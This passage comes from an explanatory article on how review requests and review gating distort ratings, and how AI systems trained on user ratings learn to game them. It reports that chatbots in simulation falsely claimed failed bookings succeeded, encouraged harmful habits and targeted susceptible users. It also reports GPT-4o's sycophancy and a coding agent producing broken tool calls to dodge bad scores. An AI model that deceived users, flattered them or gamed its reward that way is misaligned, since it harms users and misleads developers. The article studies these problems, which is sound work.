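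Karaman uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the reviewers' private ratings differ from those of all survey takers. It was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones, so the invited group was much more representative. But the invitations did not make the average rating more accurate. In a simulation of a typical hotel, the average private rating, converted to five stars, was 4.41. The average public rating was 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited no one. Very satisfied guests were the largest group, and they were overrepresented to a similar degree in both cases.

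Some guests also changed their rating when they made it public. Uninvited reviewers had to visit the hotel's page, where they saw its average rating and latest reviews. Among guests who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 40% of uninvited reviewers gave more than one star in public, compared with 4% of invited reviewers, who did not see the average while they wrote. Inertia may explain some of this gap, because the hotel group filled in invited guests' stars by halving their private rating and rounding up. But uninvited reviewers changed their ratings more when their experience was further from the displayed average, which suggests that they were conforming to it. This moved extreme ratings towards the middle, which partly made up for the shortage of moderate reviewers.

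All these comparisons start from people who had already answered a survey. Only about 2% of guests did so, and Karaman could track only members of the loyalty programme. The average over all guests may therefore differ from 4.41, and the study can't show by how much.

### Why people with moderate experiences stay silent

The usual explanation for extremity bias is that people get more out of sharing a wonderful or terrible experience than an ordinary one. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, suggest that people with ordinary experiences may forget about reviewing, or stop treating it as a priority, sooner than others.

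In their model, each customer who is still considering a review writes one with probability r in each period. Those who don't write one then stop considering it with probability φ. Suppose 100 guests had extreme experiences and 100 had moderate ones. For both groups r is 0.1, but φ is 0.2 for the extreme group and 0.5 for the moderate group. In the first period, each group writes 10 reviews. In the third, the extreme group writes 100 × 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.8)², or 5.2, and the moderate group writes 100 × 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5)², or 2.0.

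Suppose a reminder just before the third period brings back everyone who dropped out without writing. The groups then write 8.3 and 8.6 reviews, and the extreme share falls from 72% to 49%. If the two groups dropped out at the same rate and differed only in how much they wanted to write, a reminder would normally raise the extreme share in the model.

Brandes and colleagues tested the effect of review reminders with a large European travel platform in the summer of 2017. The platform sent each customer a first reminder 1, 2, 5 or 9 days after the end of their trip, with the delay chosen at random. The data contain 189,842 hotel bookings and 35,238 reviews on a six-point scale. They counted a rating of 1, 2, 3 or 6 as extreme. On the first day after the trip, 55% of reviews from customers who had received a reminder were extreme, compared with 61% from customers who had not. Comparisons on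 later days gave similar results, and the reminder reduced the share of extreme reviews at both ends of the scale.

This is good evidence that a reminder to everyone brings in more customers with moderate opinions, but weaker evidence about why. In the model, the email only returns people to the pool. The actual email also contained a link to the review form, which made writing easier. That may matter most to customers with little to say, and if so, the share of extreme reviews would fall even if nobody had forgotten anything.

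### Requests on Airbnb and TripAdvisor

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings with no reviews. If a guest had not written a review within eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review, good or bad. The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37%, and lowered the average rating by 0.07 stars, from about 4.5 to 4.4.

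The additional reviews were more negative than the others, but still mostly positive. For every 100 guests, the coupon brought in about 6.3 more five-star reviews, 4.6 more with four stars, 1.4 more with three stars and 0.5 more with one or two stars. If the coupon did not change what the other guests wrote, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars.

Airbnb, not the host, offered the coupon, so guests had little reason to repay it with a kind review. Some dissatisfied guests still stayed silent. Even with the coupon, Fradkin and Holtz found fewer customer complaints among reviewed trips than among unreviewed ones, so the average of 4.4 is probably still too high. Both groups received a reminder, so the experiment measures what the coupon added, not the effect of asking.

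On TripAdvisor, by contrast, requests raised the average rating. Hotels that joined the site's programme for collecting reviews got 34.3% more reviews a month, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. Gao and colleagues also found that organic reviews, which guests write without an invitation, fell by 15.5%. According to Wang, ratings rose most for smaller, cheaper, less popular and lower-rated hotels.

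Nearly all of the rise came from the solicited reviews. In additional checks, Gao and colleagues estimated that organic ratings rose by only 0.03 to 0.05 stars. A hotel that used to get 100 reviews a month would now get about 134, roughly 84 organic and 50 solicited. To raise the average by 0.151 stars, the solicited reviews would have to average about 0.3 or 0.4 stars higher than the organic ones.

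Solicited reviews were also less informative. Guests who were asked for a review wrote more about general satisfaction and polite staff, and less about details such as parking, breakfast and the internet connection. Someone reading these reviews may learn that other guests liked the hotel but still be unable to judge whether it would suit them.

### When a request corrects the score

Whether a request raises or lowers a score depends on who was writing before and whom the request brings in. The company from the opening example, with its true average of 3.4, could publish any of these scores:

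| Situation | Share of five-star users who rate | Share of three-star users who rate | Share of one-star users who rate | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requests, mostly complaints | 10% | 2% | 20% | 2.82 |
| No requests, mostly praise | 20% | 5% | 5% | 4.36 |
| Request to everyone, equal response | 40% | 40% | 40% | 3.40 |
| Request mainly to pleased users | 90% | 50% | 10% | 4.45 |

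Asking everyone for a rating raises the score from 2.82 to 3.40 if earlier ratings were mostly complaints, and lowers it from 4.36 to 3.40 if they were mostly praise. Both changes make the score accurate. But a company with mostly complaints could also raise its score to 4.45 by asking mainly pleased users, and anyone who saw only that the score had risen could not tell whether it had been corrected or inflated.

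The Airbnb result looks like a correction of a score that was too high. Because hosts and guests rate each other, some unhappy guests may not have left reviews until the coupon prompted them to. With the score so high, the additional reviews could easily lower it.

The rise on TripAdvisor is harder to interpret. Unhappy guests may have been overrepresented in the organic reviews, in which case the invitations corrected the score. Karaman found that very dissatisfied guests were the most likely to post without an invitation. But in her simulations, the average rating was nearly the same whether hotels invited everyone or no one, so a broad invitation would not have raised the score by 0.15 stars at those hotels. The two results may still be compatible, because her hotels were already highly rated and the effect on TripAdvisor was largest at lower-rated hotels.

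Hotels may also have chosen whom to invite. Karaman cites a 2018 Guardian report that some used TripAdvisor's tool to contact only guests they expected to be positive. A third possibility is that guests are kinder when the hotel itself asks. Dividing the 0.151 stars between these explanations would require private ratings from all guests, including those the hotels did not invite. The same uncertainty applies to Steam's review prompt, except that developers could not choose who saw it, because Steam showed it after a fixed amount of play.

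Even asking every customer for a review may barely change who writes one. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, studied a South Korean clothing retailer whose customers reviewed only about 9% of their purchases. From the start of each month, the retailer texted customers to ask for reviews until its monthly allowance of free messages ran out. A customer could therefore miss the request because their parcel arrived a few days later than a similar customer's.

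The messages increased the number of reviews on average, but Choi and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.4% for products that had none, compared with 1.7% for the products where messages worked best. They think people find it hard to be the first to review something. The early score of a new product therefore depends almost entirely on volunteers, even when a company asks satisfied and dissatisfied customers alike. An additional review also helps buyers most when a product has few. In those cases, one more review reduced the share of orders that customers sent back by up to 11.9%.

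### Review gating

To ask only pleased customers, a company first has to find out who they are. Review gating usually does this with a private question. The vendor blog ReviewTrackers' *What Businesses Need to Know About Google’s Review Policy* describes the aim as getting reviews from likely promoters while separating out customers who need a follow-up because they had a bad experience. A typical version has three steps:

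1. After a purchase, the customer receives a message such as "How did we do?" and answers with a number or a thumb. Only the company sees the answer.
2. Software chooses the next page according to the answer. A pleased customer sees a thank-you and a button that opens the company's page on a public review site. An unhappy customer sees a form that asks what went wrong and sends the reply to a manager.
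3. Pleased customers post on the public site. Most unhappy customers have already had their say and do not look for another place to repeat it.

Suppose a company with 1,000 users has the same mix as before: 500 would give five stars, 200 three and 300 one. All of them answer the private question, but the company sends only the 500 five-star users to the public site, where 40% of them post. In each of the other two groups, 5% find the site on their own and post. The public sees 200 fives, 10 threes and 15 ones, which average 4.64. The company knows from the private answers that the true average is 3.4.

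If the company had shown everyone the same button and 40% of each group had used it, the company would have received 400 public reviews instead of 225, with an average of 3.4. Gating therefore reduces the number of public reviews and makes their average misleading.

The form for unhappy customers is useful, since a manager who hears about a cold meal can apologise or refund it. The distortion comes from not showing these customers the public button as well. A company can offer both the form and the button to everyone, whatever they answered.

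A company can choose which customers to ask for reviews without this software. A waiter can mention reviews only at cheerful tables, and an online shop can skip customers who have asked for a refund. An AI system that predicts who is satisfied could do the same without asking a screening question first.

Giving people somewhere else to complain may reduce public criticism even if the company invites everyone. Before the full launch, Karaman's hotel group tested invitations to post reviews on its own website at randomly chosen hotels. Over 120 days, one-star reviews of those hotels on TripAdvisor fell by 48% compared with the other hotels, while the numbers of two- to five-star reviews did not clearly change. Karaman suggests that people who write one-star reviews want to report one awful stay and then stop, whereas people who write five-star reviews may enjoy reviewing and post on several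 sites.

This estimate is shaky because the trial included only 151 American hotels and one-star reviews were rare. Karaman's model implies that these hotels received about 27 of them on TripAdvisor after the trial began, instead of about 50. The trial also seems to have lasted only a week, so it is surprising that one-star reviews would halve over four months. The explanation is plausible, but it needs a larger test.

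### The FTC's rule and guides

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a rule specifically about reviews and testimonials. It took effect on October 21, 2024, and lets courts impose civil penalties for knowing violations. As published by the FTC (2024), the rule prohibits:

- creating, selling or buying fake reviews and testimonials
- giving compensation for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
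- certain reviews and testimonials by company insiders who do not clearly disclose their connection
- running a review site that falsely claims to be independent of the company
- certain ways of suppressing negative reviews
- selling or buying fake signs of influence on social media, such as followers

The FTC's ban on suppressing negative reviews is fairly narrow. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), it covers unfounded legal threats, physical threats, intimidation and certain false public accusations that a business uses to prevent or remove a negative review. It also bars a business from hiding negative reviews on its own website while representing that it shows most or all reviews.

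None of these provisions covers asking only happy customers for reviews. The customers are real and describe their own experience, nobody pays them for praise, and the company does not threaten unhappy customers or delete what they write. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff confirm that the rule does not specifically prohibit selective requests, but warn that they could still violate the FTC Act, the general law against unfair or deceptive commercial practices.

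The rule lets a business reward people for reviews if it neither requires nor implies that the reviews must be positive. Airbnb's coupon would have been acceptable under this provision, but a $5 coupon for customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit" would not. A business also doesn't break the rule by selecting people it expects to be positive and offering them a reward, though it may break the Act.

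Companies that send general review requests have some protection under the bans on fake and insider reviews. If a company emails every buyer and one happens to be an employee who writes a false review, the company is not liable for that review under the bans. By contrast, the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the example of a company that pays its employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

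The FTC explains how it applies the Act to selective requests in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). Under Section 255.2(d), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper in *Accentuate the positive, don’t eliminate the negative* (2025), advertisers should not procure, suppress or organise reviews in ways that distort or misrepresent what consumers think of their products. "Procuring" can include asking for reviews. The section concerns the effect on the whole set of reviews, so it can apply even when each review is honest.

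The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, not binding rules, so a company that ignores them has not automatically broken the law. The FTC can act if it investigates and has reason to believe the practice is unlawful under the Act, but it cannot rely on the civil penalties that come with the 2024 rule.

In July 2025 the FTC applied the Act to selective requests in a case against NextMed, a telemedicine company that sold weight-loss programmes. The conduct dated from 2022, before the rule existed. According to the FTC's announcement, the complaint accused NextMed of selectively asking satisfied customers for positive reviews. DLA Piper believes this was the first case in which the FTC alleged that such requests can violate the Act. The same count accused NextMed of paying customers to remove or change honest negative reviews, and of disputing negative reviews on the review site Trustpilot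 without a reasonable basis. According to the complaint, Trustpilot had noticed the manipulation and told NextMed about it.

The case ended in a settlement. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, reports that the final order in December required NextMed and its two founders to pay $150,000 and barred them from manipulating reviews, including by requesting them selectively. The case also involved fake testimonials, unsupported weight-loss claims and misleading prices, so the $150,000 doesn't indicate what review gating alone would cost a company.

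Because NextMed settled, no court had to decide in this case whether selective requests are unfair by themselves. The FTC has also not said how much selection it would tolerate. DLA Piper gives the example of a food truck owner who asks a favourite customer for a review, but not the customer who said the taco was the worst they had ever eaten. The FTC is unlikely to sue that owner. A sensible test would be how much the requests change the score, since asking one favourite customer out of thousands barely changes it.

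### Google's policy

Google's rules for reviews on Google Maps are stricter than the FTC's rule. In October 2022, Google added a ban on discouraging or prohibiting negative reviews and on "selectively soliciting positive reviews from customers", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Review Guidelines Updated* (2022). The ban is in Google's policy on fake engagement, and Google says it will remove such engagement. An honest review by a real customer can therefore break the policy because of how the business chose whom to ask. Google has a similar ban in its separate Customer Reviews programme, where it also forbids businesses to offer any incentive for reviews.

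In 2026, Google kept the ban on selective requests in its Maps policy and added rules about how staff ask for reviews. Widewail's *Google Just Doubled Down on Review Integrity. Here’s Your Playbook* (2026) reported a March update covering staff behaviour and pressure on customers at the premises. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Reviews Policy To Restrict Staff Mentions & Solicitations* (2026) reported that on April 17 Google also prohibited businesses from telling staff to solicit a certain number of reviews, or reviews with specific content such as an employee's name. PPC Land's *Google Maps is now asking users if businesses paid for their reviews* describes the resulting policy, which also bans incentives for posting a review or for changing or removing a negative one.

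The ban on quotas may reduce selective requests as well as pressure on customers. A waiter who has to collect ten reviews a week will probably ask the customers who seem to be enjoying themselves, even if the manager never said to skip the others.

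## How systems trained on ratings come to influence them

A program whose training rewards high ratings can end up requesting reviews from the customers who seem happy, even if it has no concept of happiness or reviews. A waiter with a review quota can do the same deliberately, by looking for tables that seem happy.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward can be a user's rating, but few users give one, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating and use its predictions as the reward.

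The algorithm adjusts the system based only on the reward. If one chatbot reply earns five stars because the chatbot booked the right flight, and another because the chatbot falsely claimed to have done so, training reinforces both. Better service raises ratings, but so do flattery, well-timed rating requests and hiding mistakes, and training favours whichever of these the system happens to try and users reward. The system doesn't need to want good ratings or know that they exist. When researchers write that a model "learned" to do something, they mean that training made that behaviour more common.

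### A program that learns when to ask

Suppose a language-learning app uses a program to decide when to ask users for a rating, and the program's reward is the average rating. The program can't change the lessons. It can ask at any of four moments, which are equally common, and every user it asks responds. Users give an average of 4.8 stars after completing a week of lessons, 4.3 after an ordinary lesson, 3.9 when they open the app and 2.9 after failing a lesson.

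Asking another group for ratings raises the current mean, M, only if that group's mean, g, is higher than M. As M rises, a group that used to raise it can start to lower it.

The program starts by asking half the time at each moment. After each batch of ratings, it adjusts the four probabilities in whatever direction raises the mean. The slope of the mean with respect to one moment's probability is (g − M) / S, where S is the sum of the four probabilities. If each probability moves by half its slope, within the limits of 0% and 100%, the results are:

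| Updates so far | Week completed | Ordinary lesson | App opened | Lesson failed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.98 |
| 1 | 71% | 58% | 48% | 23% | 4.22 |
| 2 | 85% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 4.44 |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 8% | 0% | 4.59 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.80 |

At first, the program asks for ratings more often after ordinary lessons, because 4.3 is above the starting average. Once the average passes 4.3, it asks less often after those lessons, and it ends up asking only people who have just completed a week. The average has risen by 0.82 stars, though the lessons haven't changed. The program doesn't need the formula, because it could vary the probabilities at random and keep the settings that produced higher averages.

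The program's behavior depends heavily on the choice of reward. If the reward were the sum, over all answers, of the rating minus 3, the program would ask at every moment where the average rating is above 3. It would still skip people who had just failed a lesson, but it would keep asking the other three groups, and the average would settle at 4.33.

The software company Cursor uses a reward of this second kind, though for code suggestions rather than rating prompts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the company's model, which suggests code as a programmer types. In the paper's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average, so the model scores highest by showing nothing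 whenever p is below 25%.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they wrote about as much code. Nearly all of the rise in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor wanted to leave these out because a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer. Not showing a rating prompt to someone who has just failed a lesson helps them much less, and it removes their opinion from the score.

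The missing ratings can also distort later training. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) analyses systems that receive an early signal of an outcome and then choose which final outcomes to measure. This selective measurement can bias what a system learns unless its updates correct for it. If the language app used its ratings to improve its lessons, it would have no ratings from people whose lessons went badly.

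### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what training on user ratings can do to a chatbot. They built four settings with simulated users:

| Setting | The simulated user | What became common after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouraging the habit |
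| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Claiming success, or putting the user off booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views |

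The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both sets, and repeated the process with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

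In the booking setting, a user might ask for tickets to *Hamilton* as an anniversary present for their parents. The booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had gone through. The user is delighted and gives a high rating because they don't yet know that they have no tickets.

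The other settings are harder to interpret as influence on a rating alone. The users in therapy talk were asking for encouragement, so they got something they wanted at that moment, even though it was bad for them. In action advice, the model changed what people did, and the researchers had arranged for the harmful action to go well for the user, which could raise later ratings.

They tried to fix the problem by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. GPT-4o-mini was shown the failed booking and told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. It still let many of these conversations through, probably because discouraging someone from a trip can look like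 ordinary advice.

### Why training can single out a few users

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem probably don't want it to encourage the habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user's background description hinted at whether they were easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits and gave appropriate answers to nearly everyone else.

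Some invented ratings show why so small a group can matter. Suppose susceptible users give 9 for encouragement and 5 for sound advice, and everyone else gives 2 for encouragement and 7 for sound advice. The average ratings are then:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 5 = 6.96
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04

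A model that treats all users alike scores best by giving sound advice, but one that can tell the groups apart scores slightly higher by encouraging the susceptible users. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.08 points, but training can still reinforce this behavior because the difference in score is large within those conversations.

A model can learn to target susceptible users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the descriptions differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model still learned to treat the groups differently. In another version, both groups opened with the same messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the cues are weak,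 targeting also harms people who would never have rewarded the behaviour.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce hidden failures and selective treatment, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions, though those evaluators weren't users of a product.

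### Goodbyes on Meta AI

The clearest evidence from a real product comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which users do for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to them.

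| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

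The goodbyes explain very little of the increase in hearts, though. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of these messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone. But the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, so by that measure users gave more hearts even though the answers were less useful.

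### What a thumbs-up depends on

A different team at Meta examined why ratings like these make a poor training target. In Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, the product is a set of AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team improved the underlying model over 15 versions, mainly to increase how much people used it. It also trained models to predict several user reactions, including the thumbs-up, and found four problems with them:

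- People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.
- They rarely give one to an early clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later. The predictor therefore favours long answers over questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply.
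- The predictor relies too heavily on how the user already felt earlier in the conversation.

Some of these problems give a chatbot more opportunity to raise its score than others. Many training methods compare several replies to the same message, so if the predictor gives every reply in a romantic role-play an extra point, the point cancels out. The extra point still matters if the developer compares scores across conversations, or if the chatbot can steer a conversation towards role-play. A bonus for saying goodnight doesn't cancel out, because one reply can include a goodnight and another can leave it out.

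Nie and colleagues chose to use the thumbs-up predictor as one of several scores for ranking sample replies, rather than as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They then picked training examples from the ranked replies. This optimizes the model less strongly for predicted thumbs-ups, since the other scores also affect which replies it learns from.

A failed release influenced this decision. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, far more often than most successful versions had, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal test conversations. In the live test, the number of people using it barely changed, and they used it 2.9% less. The reward model that favored Version 12 was trained on paid annotators' preferences rather than thumbs-up ratings, so the failure isn't evidence about thumbs-up ratings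 in particular, but it does illustrate that a predicted score can rise sharply while actual use falls slightly.

Some odd habits that develop during training don't come from the reward. In one experiment, Han and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the model could gain nothing by using more. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, apparently because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. To tell whether ratings caused a change in behaviour, a developer needs to compare the result with training that leaves the ratings out, as Han and colleagues did.

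### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

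OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in the short term while serving them badly, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the main cause.

User reactions also helped the update pass its final checks. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and decided to trust users' positive reactions. If people reward agreeable answers both in training and in the trial, the trial will make the flattering model look like an improvement.

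### Avoiding a bad score

A system can also raise its average score by producing fewer outcomes that get scored. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases from Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns users' responses to Composer's work into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

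The way training shifts probabilities is enough to explain Composer's broken calls, without the company's claim that Composer "figured out" the trick and did it deliberately. Training made failed attempts less likely but didn't penalize broken calls, because the company had thrown those examples away. The probabilities of everything Composer might do next must add up to 1, so something else had to become more likely, and broken calls were one of the few options that were never penalized.

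Cursor's Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions. Whether a system asks too many questions or too few can depend on which step of a conversation is scored.

Composer's rewards came from what users did, such as keeping or discarding its code, so they weren't strictly satisfaction ratings. But leaving a likely failure unscored keeps out a probable low score, just as not asking an unhappy guest for a review does.

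### Influences that remain predictions

The evidence for different kinds of influence varies a great deal:

| Influence | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|
| Flattery or a more cheerful tone | Real products: GPT-4o, and the live test by Han and colleagues |
| Ending a chat early, when people tend to react | Real product: the same live test |
| Avoiding outcomes that would get a bad score | Real product: Composer |
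| Hiding a failure from the user | Simulation: the booking task by Williams and colleagues |
| Treating susceptible users differently | Simulation: the therapy task in the same study |
| Choosing when to show a rating prompt | Prediction |
| Lowering expectations before the user gives a rating | Prediction |

The prediction about rating prompts is the safer of the two because it follows from arithmetic. If a program controls the prompt, its reward is the average rating, and it can tell pleased users from displeased ones, training will push it towards asking the pleased ones. Cursor's code suggestions show that a deployed model can learn when not to make a suggestion. Meta's chatbot didn't control when users could give a heart, but training still moved its conversations towards the point where users tend to give one. There is no published case of a system that learned to time a satisfaction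 request. In many products, ordinary app code sets the timing, so the model can't learn it.

A chatbot trained on ratings might learn to open with "This is a hard one, and I may not get it right" if that led users to rate the same answer more highly. The experiments on underselling AI systems have had conflicting results on whether it would. Where high expectations raise ratings, the same training would produce boasting instead. If some users respond better to modesty and others to confidence, a model that can tell them apart might learn to be modest with the first group and confident with the second, as the model in the therapy task learned to give some users encouragement and others sound advice.

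The closest recent evidence comes from Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) at Google DeepMind. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, they analysed about 2,100 conversations that people had rated from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They measured how far each message moved from the previous one and from the user's goal. People were more satisfied when a conversation recovered from a poor start than when it began well and then became erratic. Gooding and Grefenstette call this the "broken promise" effect.

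This fits the idea that a good start raises expectations that the rest of the conversation fails to meet. But the conversations that recovered from a poor start also ended better, so people may have been rating the ending or whether they got what they came for. To show that a poor start helps, the study would need to compare it with a good start followed by an equally good finish. The study also did not assign starts at random.

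Gooding and Grefenstette propose using these patterns as a reward for training. In 68% of cases, a model given only the patterns, and none of the words, picked the conversation that the user had rated higher. Combining it with a language model that was given the transcript raised this to 80%. If a developer trained a chatbot on such a score, and the score favoured recoveries, a weak opening could increase the chatbot's reward. The researchers tested only how well the score predicts ratings and did not train a chatbot on it.

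Common training methods may also make this kind of tactic hard to learn. Nie and colleagues train only the last reply in a conversation, so a warning five messages earlier gets no credit for a good rating at the end. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. A chatbot could still put a modest opening and the answer in the same reply. Longer tasks may remove this obstacle. The Cursor team expects agents to work for hours before a user judges the whole result, and a reward for that result can reinforce everything the agent told the user along the way.

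No published experiment from 2026 or earlier seems to test either prediction by training a system on ratings. Both tests would be fairly easy to run with simulated users. Researchers could let a model choose when to show the rating prompt, or let it write a short forecast before each task, while keeping the quality of its work fixed. Any rise in ratings would then have to come from the timing or the forecast. The forecast test would be much more convincing with real people, because a simulated user's response to disappointment is only another model's estimate of how a person would respond.

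### The case for learning from users

User feedback contains information that developers would struggle to get elsewhere. Users know what they were trying to do, while paid annotators follow written guidelines and don't have to rely on the answer. OpenAI still says thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The Meta study supports this up to a point. Before Han and colleagues trained any chatbot on hearts, they checked whether their reward model could predict how many hearts ten earlier versions of the chatbot had received. The correlation between its scores and the actual changes in hearts was 0.95. New users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher also had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users, because people who already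 liked the chatbot may both give hearts and return. But hearts probably have some connection to satisfaction, since otherwise they would be unlikely to predict who stays.

Cursor's results are also encouraging. In a live comparison, training on user responses increased the share of Composer's edits that remained in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The Cursor team argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done, so they soon complain about each trick and the company can fix it. This argument is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less so for failures that users don't notice, or notice only after they have given their rating, as in the booking task.

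Developers can choose measures that are harder to raise without improving the system's work. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and also began to measure how much of the accepted code people kept. Someone may accept a poor suggestion in a hurry, but they are less likely to leave it in the finished program.

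Developers can also make feedback easier to give. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They built an interface that helped people explain what was wrong with an answer, and 20 participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. If more people explained their complaints, developers would depend less on the few who give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye. But the study was small, and the researchers didn't train a model on the feedback they collected.

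A third approach is to filter the feedback before learning from it. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was a separate model that saw the user's request and reaction, but not the attempt. The users were simulated, and most experiments took place in WebShop, an imitation online store where the user knew whether the purchase was right.

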